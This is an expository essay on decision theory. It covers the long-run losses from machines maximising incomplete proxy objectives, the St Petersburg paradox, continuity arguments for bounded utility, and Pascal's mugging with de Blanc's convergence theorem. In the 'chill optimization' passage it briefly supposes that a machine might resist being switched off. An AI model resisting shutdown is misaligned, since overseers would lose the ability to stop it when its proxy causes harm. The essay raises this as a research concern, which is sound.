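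Even here, the outcome depends on how low happiness can go. If it could fall to −10, happiness in the best state would be about −0.26, and Minimal Balance would hold. The machine would end with a true utility of about −1.4, compared with 7.2 in the best state.

Minimal Balance is a weak condition and supports only a weak conclusion, that the machine's result falls short of the best feasible state. The same is true of most things people do. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum in the status quo, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the status quo. By Theorem 1, a machine whose path converges will then end in a state worse than the status quo.

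Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. A best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state, so it can't be one of the states that are worse under Actual Balance.

Neth finds the stronger condition plausible for the university department. The department's papers have some significance now, and if their significance fell to the lowest possible level, no number of extra papers would make up for it. He compares the idea to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there.

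The happiness and beauty example satisfies Actual Balance from some starting points but not others. If the world starts with 3 of each attribute, its true utility is 6, and no feasible state without beauty has more than 4.25, so the condition holds. If it starts with 2 of each, the machine increases true utility, so the condition fails.

Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is still useful because it turns a question about the shape of abstract sets into one that people can argue about for a particular attribute, which is whether losing all of it would be worse than how things are now, whatever we got in return.

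Compactness can help to answer that question. Suppose the feasible states at least as good as the starting state form a compact set. Each unmentioned attribute then has a lowest level among those states. If the attribute's physical minimum is below that level, no feasible state with the attribute at its minimum is as good as the starting state, and Actual Balance follows. For the world that starts with 2 of each attribute, the lowest level of beauty is the threshold of −0.26 found earlier. The argument also supports Neth's complaint that compactness alone is too weak, because compactness does not determine how low the physical minima are.

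The conditions need different amounts of information about what people value:

| Condition | Changes to the utility function that preserve it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness at every level | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | preferences over gambles |
| Compactness at every level above the floor | any continuous change that keeps the ranking | the ranking of states |
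| Actual Balance | any change that keeps the ranking | the ranking of states |
| Minimal Balance | any change that keeps the same best states | which feasible states are best |

Neth proves that compactness still holds under the changes in the first row, and also proves the results for the two Balance conditions. The second row follows from the derivation above. Minimal Balance is so weak that it would still hold if we gave the best feasible states a utility of 1 and all other states 0. Actual Balance doesn't require a complete ranking, since it compares the starting state only with states in which a particular attribute is at its minimum.

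### Two measures of loss

The Balance conditions establish that there is a loss but not how large it is, so Neth defines two measures of its size. Ideal proxy loss is true utility at the best feasible state minus true utility where the proxy is maximised. Actual proxy loss is the same difference with the present state in place of the best feasible one. Minimal Balance ensures that ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance ensures that actual proxy loss is positive. Ideal proxy loss is always at least as large as actual proxy loss, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the present one.

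| Starting state | True utility | Loss against the optimum | Loss against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | x + y | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | x + y | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | sigmoid of x + y | 0.0128 | 0.0116 |
| (2, 2) | sigmoid of x + y | 0.0128 | −0.0039 |

Replacing x + y with the sigmoid keeps the sign of every entry (a negative loss is a gain) but changes the proportions between entries. For the world that starts at (3, 3), the loss against the status quo is 73% of the loss against the optimum when utility is x + y, and 91% when it is the sigmoid. The size of a loss, unlike its sign, therefore depends on preferences over gambles.

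Neth uses the loss against the optimum to decide when a proxy is worth using. Suppose that finding out what people really value and measuring all of it reduces utility by some amount, c. If people can then maximise true utility, doing so is at least as good as using the proxy exactly when c is no greater than the loss against the optimum. In the first two rows of the table, people should be willing to give up as much as 2.40 units of utility to include beauty in the objective, even in the world that starts at (2, 2), where using the proxy is better than doing nothing.

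Both measures assume that only one state maximises the proxy. If several do, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility as a worst case.

### Stopping early and changing the proxy

The world may pass through a better state than the one it ends in. Suppose the world starts at (2, 2) and the machine uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, so true utility rises from 4 to 6. The machine then begins to trade beauty for happiness, and true utility falls to 4.25. Anyone who switched the machine off at the peak would gain 2 units instead of 0.25.

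Neth calls this strategy "chill optimization" because people run the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, so the strategy works the same way with or without a floor. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the start. The harm may also appear only after a delay, or something unrelated to the machine may be making things worse. A machine might resist being switched off, although Neth expects that problem to be easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every state.

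He is more critical of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plan to keep updating the proxy according to the sensitivities of the attributes, partly because its guarantee assumes compactness, which rules out a floor. Their assumption that U is concave also rules out a floor, since a concave function that always increases must fall without limit as its input decreases.

But this objection is weaker than his point that nobody can measure the sensitivities. In any given state, replacing U with V multiplies every attribute's sensitivity by the same positive number, 1/(1 − U)². At s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the sensitivities are 0.37 and 2.72 for U, and 0.022 and 0.163 for V. The order is the same, so designers who follow the plan would choose the same attributes and reach the same best state. The plan therefore works for any utility function that has a floor and is a smooth, order-preserving rescaling of one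 that meets the original assumptions.

### The long run, other proxies and uncertainty

Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run. He cites Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before proxies fail.

The model also covers only incomplete proxies. Cross and colleagues take up proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly.

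Theorem 1 covers correlated proxies, and Neth thinks it helps explain why the correlations break down when a machine optimises the proxy. If people care about x and the machine maximises y, then x is an unmentioned attribute, so the machine drives it to its minimum. The model would need probabilities to represent the belief that x and y are correlated.

In an appendix, he sketches a way to add uncertainty. Each state becomes a gamble, and each number s_i becomes the expected amount of an attribute, or a risk-weighted version of it. The theorems still hold. He notes that true utility would then depend only on these amounts, although people may also care about correlations between attributes.

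The version with plain expected amounts also can't represent the effect of a floor. The expected amount of each attribute is zero both in the certain state s1 = s2 = 0 and in a coin toss between (10, −10) and (−10, 10), so the model must rank them as equally good. A person who maximises expected V gets −0.667 from the certain state and −0.99995 from the coin toss, while one who maximises expected U gets −2 and −22,026. Both prefer the certain state, but they would accept very different chances of the coin toss to avoid a smaller loss, and a function of expected amounts can't capture that difference.

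## Infinite gambles, continuity and the case for bounded utility

Neth's independent reasons for rejecting unbounded utility come from a debate about gambles that began with a coin game in 1713. Most of the debate concerns enormous prizes, and so whether utility has an upper bound, but its main argument also applies to enormous penalties and a lower bound.

### The St Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, and the prize is then 2^n dollars, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payment:

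(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so someone who judges gambles by their average payment should give everything they own for a ticket, but hardly anyone would. Nicolaus Bernoulli described games of this kind in a letter of 1713, and the name comes from the St Petersburg academy that published his cousin Daniel's solution in 1738. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, writes that people will rarely pay more than $10 for a version with prizes half as large.

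One reply is that no casino has unlimited money. Peters calculates that the average payment in his version drops to $15 if prizes can't exceed about a billion dollars. Another is that nobody would sell tickets, because the seller's expected loss is infinite. Peters finds both replies unsatisfying because they give reasons why the problem would never arise but don't solve it.

Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to treat utility as the logarithm of wealth, so that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Gabriel Cramer had suggested the square root in 1728. With the logarithm, each extra toss adds only about 0.69 to the utility of the prize while halving its probability, so the expected utility is finite. A player who owns nothing else values the game at $4. A player with $1,000 would pay up to about $10.95 for a ticket, and a millionaire up to about $20.88.

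In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger replied that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the player has wealth W and the prize for heads on toss n is W × e^(2^n) − W. Winning multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2^n), which raises its logarithm by 2^n. The expected gain in utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + … For a player with $1,000, the first four prizes are about $6,400, $54,000, $3 million and $8.9 billion.

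The same trick works against any utility function without a ceiling. For every n there is some prize x_n with a utility of at least 2^n, and a game that pays x_n if it ends on toss n has infinite expected utility. If utility has a ceiling, the trick fails, because no prize has a utility of 2^n once 2^n exceeds the ceiling. Kenneth Arrow stated the argument in this general form in 1951. Peters (2011) reports in *Menger 1934 revisited* that prominent economists such as Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz accepted it. Muller and Marwala (2019) report in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* that a bound on utility or on the number of tosses is still the most popular explanation of the paradox.

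### Peters's objection to Menger

Peters thinks Menger made a mathematical mistake. Even if the prizes have infinite expected utility, it doesn't follow that the player would pay any price for a ticket, because paying reduces utility, and the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Menger left out this loss, which in Bernoulli's own calculation is ln W − ln(W − P) for a player with wealth W who pays P.

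To compare the gain with the loss, Peters considers a version of Menger's game that stops after a fixed number of tosses and refunds the ticket if none of them lands heads. With a limit of ten tosses, the prizes have an expected utility of 10, and a player with $1,000 would pay up to $999.95. Raising the limit brings the highest price closer to $1,000 but never above it. Peters also points out that Menger's game is a very good deal. Its smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so even a player who spends everything on a ticket is certain to profit.

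Peters is right about Menger's example, but a small change to it restores the problem. Imagine a trillionaire with logarithmic utility who can exchange their whole fortune for a gamble that leaves them with e^(2^n) dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. They have a 50% chance of ending up with about $7, a 25% chance of about $55, and overall an almost 94% chance of ending up poorer than they started. The fortune's utility is about 27.6 and the gamble's expected utility is infinite, so they make the exchange.

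Peters analyses a game with nearly the same payoffs and gets a similar result. He argues that the logarithm measures how fast a person's wealth grows if they can repeat the game, and that nobody should follow it literally when they can't. That is a reasonable view of investment, but it doesn't show that people can value single outcomes without limit.

His defence of a utility function that is unbounded above also depends on its being unbounded below. The function ln(1 + w), where w is wealth and can't be negative, still rises without limit, but it is 0 when w is 0. With this function, a player with $1,000 can lose at most about 6.9 units of utility by buying a ticket, and an infinite expected gain outweighs that. The plain logarithm, ln(w), prevents this by making the loss from bankruptcy infinite. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) defends the logarithm, describes this as a no-bankruptcy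 condition and calls the demand for bounds "methodologically inapt". A player who meets the condition turns down every gamble that could leave them with nothing, no matter how unlikely that is or how large the prize.

### Why continuity requires a ceiling and a floor

Menger relied on a judgement about what a normal person would do. A second argument relies instead on the continuity axiom, which implies that a modest gain or loss can outweigh a small enough chance of anything, however good or bad. Beckstead and Thomas trace this argument at least to Arrow in 1965, and it is the core of his boundedness theorem. Besides the usual axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and transitivity for all gambles, it has three premises:

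- People can have preferences about gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.
- If one gamble is sure to turn out at least as well as another, it is at least as good. (This is a dominance principle. Ranking the gambles by expected utility would also be enough.)
- Continuity applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose utility has no upper bound. Let A be an outcome with utility 0 and B a modestly good outcome with utility 1.

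1. For each n, choose an outcome x_n with a utility of at least 2^n. Let G be the gamble that gives x_n with probability 1/2^n.
2. Now mix G with A, so that the person gets G with some small probability p and A otherwise. Say p is one in a million.
3. Compare this mix with a cut-off version, which replaces every prize after x_N with A. The cut-off version has finitely many outcomes, and its expected utility is at least p × N. If N is two million, that is at least 2, so the cut-off version is better than B.
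4. The full mix always turns out at least as well as the cut-off version. So it is better than B too.
5. The same reasoning works for every p above zero, if N is larger than 1/p. So no mix of A and G is worse than B. But A is worse than B and B is worse than G, so continuity requires that some mix is.

If A is immediate death and B is a long and pleasant life, a person with unbounded utility would give up B for any nonzero chance of G, even if the only other possible outcome were A.

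The proof for a floor is symmetric to the one for a ceiling. Let C be crossing the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, with utility 0, and let B be leaving it there, with utility −1. If utility has no floor, then for each n there is an outcome y_n with utility at most −2^n. Let H be the gamble that gives y_n with probability 1/2^n, and let M be the mixture that gives H with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

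If we replace every disaster after y_N with C, the expected utility of the mix is at most −p × N, which is below −1 when N is larger than 1/p. The full mix always turns out at least as badly as this milder version, so it is also worse than B. This holds for every p above zero, so no mix of H and C is better than B, even though H is worse than B and B is worse than C. Continuity therefore fails again. A person whose utility has no lower bound would leave the $10 bill in the road if crossing the street added any chance of H.

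Only the second proof matters for incomplete objectives, since the theorem about unlimited loss needs utility to have no floor. The two proofs are independent, so someone who believes utility has a ceiling but no floor has to reject one of the three premises for gambles like H while accepting all of them for gambles like G. The familiar example of crossing a street for $10 doesn't settle whether that is reasonable, because its bad outcome is one person's death, while H has no worst outcome.

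### Why the original theorem allows unbounded utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in the form that covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, does not apply to G or H. Suppose utility is simply x, without bounds, and three finite-outcome gambles have expected utilities a < b < c. A mix that gives the third gamble with probability p and the first otherwise has an expected utility of a + p(c − a), which is below b whenever p is less than (b − a)/(c − a). This fraction can be arbitrarily small, but it is above zero because c is finite, so a small enough positive p always exists. The fraction would reach zero only if c were infinite.

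Hosoya (2023) proves in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* that a stronger form of continuity implies bounded utility even without infinite gambles. The condition is roughly that if a sequence of gambles approaches a gamble P, and each of them is at least as good as Q, then P is at least as good as Q. This fails if utility has no upper bound. Let the nth gamble give a 1/2^n chance of a prize worth more than 2^n, and otherwise nothing. Each gamble is better than a guaranteed outcome worth 1. But the chance of winning shrinks towards zero, so the sequence approaches a certainty of nothing, which is worse than the guaranteed outcome. A sequence of shrinking chances of growing penalties shows that the condition also fails if utility has no lower bound.

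People with unbounded utility can reasonably reply that the prizes grow as fast as the chances shrink, so the gambles never get closer to being worthless, and that the stronger condition assumes what it is meant to prove. Hosoya himself treats the bound as a problem because it excludes convenient functions such as the square root and the logarithm, and he replaces the condition with a weaker one that allows them.

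### Savage's seventh axiom

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts. An act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world, such as "$5 if it rains and nothing otherwise". Savage's first six axioms imply that people maximise expected utility when each act has finitely many outcomes. The seventh, P7, extends this to all acts. Under P7, an act that is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act is at least as good as the second act itself, and the same holds for "at least as bad".

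In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that P7, together with the other axioms, implies that utility is bounded. The St Petersburg game shows why. Let G now pay a utility of exactly 2^n if the first heads comes on toss n. G is better than any single outcome, because we can cut it off at a point where its expected utility is already higher than that outcome's. If we raise the first prize from 2 to 3 and keep the others the same, the new gamble must be better than G, since it pays more when the first toss is heads and the same otherwise. But each of the new gamble's outcomes has a finite utility, so G is better than every one of them, and P7 implies that G is at least as good as the new gamble, which is a contradiction. A version with penalties gives the same contradiction for utility that is unbounded below.

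The proof also relies on how many acts Savage considers. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, notes that Savage includes every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and that his states divide into infinitely many events with positive probability. Together these guarantee that a St Petersburg gamble is among the acts. Cassese works with a smaller set of acts and finds that utility can then be unbounded. The value of an act can include its expected utility plus an extra term, which he calls a bubble. The bubble is zero for acts whose possible utilities are bounded.

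### Aumann's argument

The economist Robert Aumann argued for a ceiling on utility in 1977 without using infinite gambles. Lehmann summarises the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. It concerns a gamble that gives a tiny chance of some prize and otherwise an immediate death. If utility has no ceiling, then however tiny the chance, some prize makes the gamble better than a long and happy life. Aumann found this very unreasonable. Beckstead and Thomas call such preferences reckless, and under expected utility theory a person is reckless exactly when their utility has no ceiling. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward, depends on the same kind of preference.

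The argument rests on an intuition about prizes too large to imagine. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, don't trust such intuitions. They cite an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. If people can't respond sensibly to that difference, their reaction to an unimaginably large prize may be a poor guide to its value.

Lehmann finds a different gap in Aumann's argument. The argument rules out an unbounded scale of finite utilities, but a long and happy life might itself have infinite utility, and perhaps nothing is better. In that case, no prize could make the gamble preferable. Assigning infinite utility to such a life requires giving up continuity, as in Pascal's wager.

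The corresponding argument for a floor is that without one, some fate is so terrible that a person would choose immediate death over a long and happy life with a one-in-a-trillion chance of that fate. People who find Aumann's original example absurd may be less sure that this choice is absurd. Beckstead and Thomas doubt a floor even more than a ceiling, but they still find unbounded preferences counterintuitive in both directions.

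### Gambles that are better than all their outcomes

An unbounded utility function also conflicts with principles that many people find more obvious than continuity. Under one of these, which Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, a gamble that is better than every possible outcome of a second gamble is better than the second gamble itself. The St Petersburg gamble, paid in utility, is better than each of its own outcomes, so the principle implies that it is better than itself. The same problem arises with two tickets to separate but identical St Petersburg games. Whatever the second ticket pays, its owner would trade the prize for the unplayed first ticket, but the second ticket can't be worse than the first because the games are identical.

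Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. For any payoff x_0, a reckless person prefers a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff x_1 to x_0 for certain, a 1/4 chance of some x_2 to x_1 for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x_3 to x_2 for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives each x_n with probability 1/2^n, starting from n = 1. For every n, the gamble is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of x_n with nothing otherwise, which is better than x_(n−1) for certain. So the gamble is better than every one of its outcomes. The argument uses only recklessness, transitivity and the dominance principle from the continuity proof. Replacing the payoffs with harms gives a gamble that is worse than every one of its outcomes.

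Russell and Isaacs describe how such preferences can cost a person money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to exchange it for a ticket to another St Petersburg game, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip to make the trade costs $50, which is less than the $100 she would gain, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so that ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, and she values it above $116 or any other finite sum. She goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have wasted the fare whatever the result, because every possible prize is finite.

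Perhaps Lin should have predicted this and stayed at home, but in another version of the story, planning ahead in this way leads her to pay to avoid free information. This time the stranger plans to visit Lin, tell her how her own ticket turned out, and then offer her the other ticket for hers plus $100. Lin can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She knows she will accept the trade whatever she hears about her ticket. Before the meeting, she thinks the trade is worse than losing $50, so she pays the $50, although she could have heard the result and refused the trade.

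Lin violates Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each event in a list that covers every possibility, even if the list is infinite. Given any result of the first coin, Lin prefers the second ticket, and given any result of the second coin, she prefers the first. Savage's sure-thing principle covers only finite lists, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting it, such as avoiding certain losses and never paying to remain ignorant, apply just as well to infinite lists.

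Some philosophers reply that Lin's choices at different times are like those of two players, each of whom acts sensibly even though the combination is bad. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would also excuse people who violate the finite principle. Their answer seems right, though it only helps against opponents who accept the finite principle for these reasons.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a weaker principle in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, under which a mix of gambles that are each better than some outcome X must be at least as good as X. Someone whose utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor can violate even this. Suppose a coin game gives a utility of 4^n if the first heads comes on an odd toss n, and −4^n if it comes on an even one. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives 2, −4, 8, −16, 32 and so on.

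We can divide this game into smaller gambles in two ways. If we group the tosses as 1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on, every part has an expected utility of at least 4. If we group them as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, every part has an expected utility below −2. By the principle and its mirror image, the whole game is at least as good as an outcome worth 3 and no better than an outcome worth −2, which is impossible. Christiano concludes that no preferences over all gambles correspond to an unbounded utility function. This example needs both unlimited goods and unlimited harms, so it doesn't apply to a person whose utility has only a ceiling, although a gamble like H is still a problem for them.

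### Restricting gambles or beliefs

People who want to keep utility unbounded can deny the first premise, that we need to rank gambles like G and H. The original theorem avoids ranking them because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but this also excludes harmless gambles such as those with a normal distribution. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, shows that a condition called truncation-continuity lets the theory include every distribution with a finite average and still allow unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms for the same purpose, and any preferences that satisfy the old axioms also satisfy the new ones.

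This works well for economists, who can choose which gambles to study. But a general theory of rational choice is supposed to cover whatever uncertainty people face, and that often involves infinitely many possibilities. Russell and Isaacs observe that before you look out of the window, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see.

Another approach accepts infinitely many possibilities but restricts what people may believe about them. A reader replying to Christiano's post argues that the trouble comes from combining unbounded utility with probabilities that make expected utility diverge. On this view, unbounded utility is acceptable if extremely good and extremely bad events are unlikely enough. For example, if a prize worth 2^n has probability 2/3^n, the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected utility is 4. If expected utility is finite, it stays finite when a person learns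 that an event with positive probability has happened, so the restriction still holds.

If every gamble under consideration has a finite expected utility, continuity holds for the same reason as in the finite case, and no gamble is better than all of its outcomes. So this approach answers both the continuity proof and the dominance argument. But it requires the person to give a St Petersburg game in utility a probability of exactly zero, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it has infinite expected utility. Ordinary updating on evidence can never raise that probability, even if the person sees someone set up the game. People whose utility has no floor would have to treat H the same way, ruling out in advance that an unlimited series of ever worse disasters has probabilities that shrink as slowly as those in H.

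### Giving up continuity

The remaining way to avoid bounded utility is to admit the gambles and deny that continuity applies to them. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) and *Decision Theory Unbound* (Goodsell 2024) defend decision theories that allow unbounded utility. The proof above shows that any such theory must abandon continuity for G and H if it ranks them and respects dominance. It then needs a rule for comparing gambles with infinite expected utility, since most people would prefer two St Petersburg tickets to one.

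*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) does this with the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. One of the infinite numbers, ω, corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, … To value the St Petersburg gamble, we count only prizes with utility up to 1, then up to 2, then up to 3, and so on. This gives expected utilities of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, a sequence that corresponds to the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. That number is infinite but much smaller than ω. A half chance of the gamble is worth half as much, as it should be.

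On this scale, any ordinary chance of something worth ω is better than the St Petersburg gamble. This ranking violates continuity. Ord thinks we can either drop the axiom or restate it to allow mixes with infinitely small probabilities. He objects to bounded utility because it changes how people must value things even in finite cases. For instance, if utility is bounded, the value that an additional happy life adds must depend on how many other people exist.

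Ord's method also has difficulties. He notes that adding up the same gamble toss by toss gives a value of ω instead of the logarithm. Russell and Isaacs also have an argument that applies to any number assigned to the gamble, hyperreal or not. A guaranteed outcome with exactly that value would be better than every prize the gamble could give, so by dominance it would have to be better than the gamble, even though the two have the same number. Dropping continuity doesn't help with the dominance argument, because that argument doesn't use continuity. A reckless person who accepts infinite gambles, transitivity and the basic dominance principle still has to accept that some gambles are better than all of their outcomes.

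Russell and Isaacs give up continuity but keep the principle that Lin violates. They find that this principle rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, or each is at least twice as bad, measured from the same baseline. Bounded utility satisfies the principle, but so do some preferences that involve infinite differences in value. In their example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. The aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, but with only three outcomes she can't keep doubling the value of her prospects forever.

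Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that preferences of this kind correspond to lists of numbers, each bounded above and below. We compare the lists like words in a dictionary, looking at a later entry only if the earlier ones are equal. Even though each entry is bounded, if a machine that maximises an incomplete proxy lowers an early entry, the harm is greater than any possible loss in the later ones. Someone can therefore reject unbounded utility for Russell and Isaacs's reasons and still believe that some losses are infinitely worse than others.

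## Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities of huge stakes

The gambles that cause problems for unbounded utility in the St Petersburg debate have infinitely many possible outcomes, and a person could reasonably doubt they will ever face one. Pascal's mugging produces a similar problem with a stranger, a small sum of money and one very large finite number.

### A threat and an offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

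The stranger is almost certainly lying, but suppose the chance that the threat is real is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction hardly changes it, so someone who maximises expected utility and counts every death equally has to pay.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims magic powers and offers happy days of life instead. Pascal's utility is unbounded, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers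 and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Neither story involves an infinite value, so a standard reply to Pascal's wager doesn't work. Critics of the wager point out that for every god who rewards belief there is a possible god who punishes it, and that since the expected utilities are all infinite, they can be said to cancel out. Some readers similarly replied to Yudkowsky that paying the stranger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. But finite expected utilities cancel out only if they are exactly equal in size. If paying makes the deaths less likely by even 1 part in 10^1000, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else in the decision. And the stranger's words are presumably some evidence, however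 weak, of what the stranger will do.

### Why the probability doesn't keep up

When Bostrom's mugger offered money, bigger promises were less believable. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the stakes rose, no promise would be large enough to make paying worthwhile.

Yudkowsky explains why a standard formal version of Occam's razor doesn't have this property. Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 1/2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe an enormous number of people. Suppose the stranger's story takes a million bits to describe, so that its probability is about 1 in 10^301,030. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, so if the stranger threatens to kill that many people, the expected number of deaths is already enormous. If each extra arrow adds 8 bits to the description,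 it divides the probability by 256. But going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 multiplies the number of deaths by about 280 billion, and the next arrow multiplies it by far more.

### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem with the mathematician Peter de Blanc in 2006. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, then proved that the trouble doesn't depend on meeting a mugger. In his model, an agent chooses an input to an unknown environment and gets utility from the output. He makes three assumptions:

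- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far.
- These probabilities never fall below some positive function that a computer could calculate from the environment's program.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is then a sum that doesn't converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so for an agent with such beliefs, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

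The proof uses a function B that grows too fast for any computer to calculate. With all programs listed in order, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs produces. For each j, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with all the evidence so far and then produces an output whose utility is at least B(j) in size. The environment's probability is at least 1/q(j), where q is a computable function. No computable function stays above B for all large j, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum does not converge.

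One way to escape the St Petersburg problem is to keep utility unbounded and believe that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. The theorem rules this out for an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously in de Blanc's sense.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. It shows that if utility is computably unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is computably unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or minus infinity. An upper bound keeps the positive part of the sum finite, so when utility is bounded above but computably unbounded below, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between paying the mugger and any other action.

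De Blanc's model assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable. He suggests dropping it, considering fewer hypotheses, or using a utility function that no computer can calculate. Some such functions are unbounded and still have finite expectations. But he thinks the simplest approach may be a bounded utility function.

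### The threshold for refusing

Suppose utility has a floor and a ceiling a distance R apart, and paying the mugger lowers utility by a fraction e of that distance, or eR. Let p be the probability that paying would prevent the disaster. No disaster can lower utility by more than R, so paying gains at most pR in expectation. The person should therefore refuse whenever p is less than e, whatever the mugger threatens.

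If five dollars is worth a trillionth of R and p is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the utility lost by paying is at least 10,000 times the expected gain, however many up-arrows the mugger uses to write the number of victims.

The exact threshold depends on the person's current utility. Someone at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 can lose at most 0.9 and gain at most 0.1. If paying the mugger lowers their utility by e, they refuse threats with a probability below about 1.1e and offers with a probability below 10e. Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet if his maximum utility were less than 10 quadrillion happy days (about 27 trillion years) above his present utility.

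Someone with a bounded utility function must still act on a threat whose probability is well above e if the disaster is bad enough. Such threats aren't Pascal's muggings, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes decision, even if the probability isn't tiny.

### Bounds that are too high

How small e is depends on how far apart the bounds are. To put this in lives, we can use the hypothetical malaria charity in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022), which prevents one death for every $2,000. Five dollars is then worth 1/400 of a life. Suppose each death lowers utility by the same amount until utility reaches its floor.

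| Deaths needed to reach the floor | The person refuses if p is below |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 3.2 trillion |
| 10^23 | 1 in 4 × 10^25 |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | a number nobody could tell from zero |

If p is 1 in 10 quadrillion, a threat to kill 25 trillion people is enough to make paying worthwhile for the person in the second row. Numbers that large are common in this debate. The person in the first row refuses to pay, but also thinks that 25 trillion deaths would be no worse than 8 billion.

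In the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a defence of bounded utility posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, a reader argued that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to scale, while a bound near 3↑↑↑↑3 makes no practical difference. The writer replied that the bound is very high, above what they hope humanity will achieve with superintelligent AI but not wildly higher, and that the post wasn't meant to be practical.

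That concedes a good deal, but even a high bound makes the mugging easier to answer. The person in the second row has to decide whether there is at least a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that a stranger can kill 25 trillion people and will spare them for five dollars. They may well decide that there isn't. Without a bound, no positive estimate is low enough to justify refusing, because the mugger can always name a bigger number.

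### Threats need a floor

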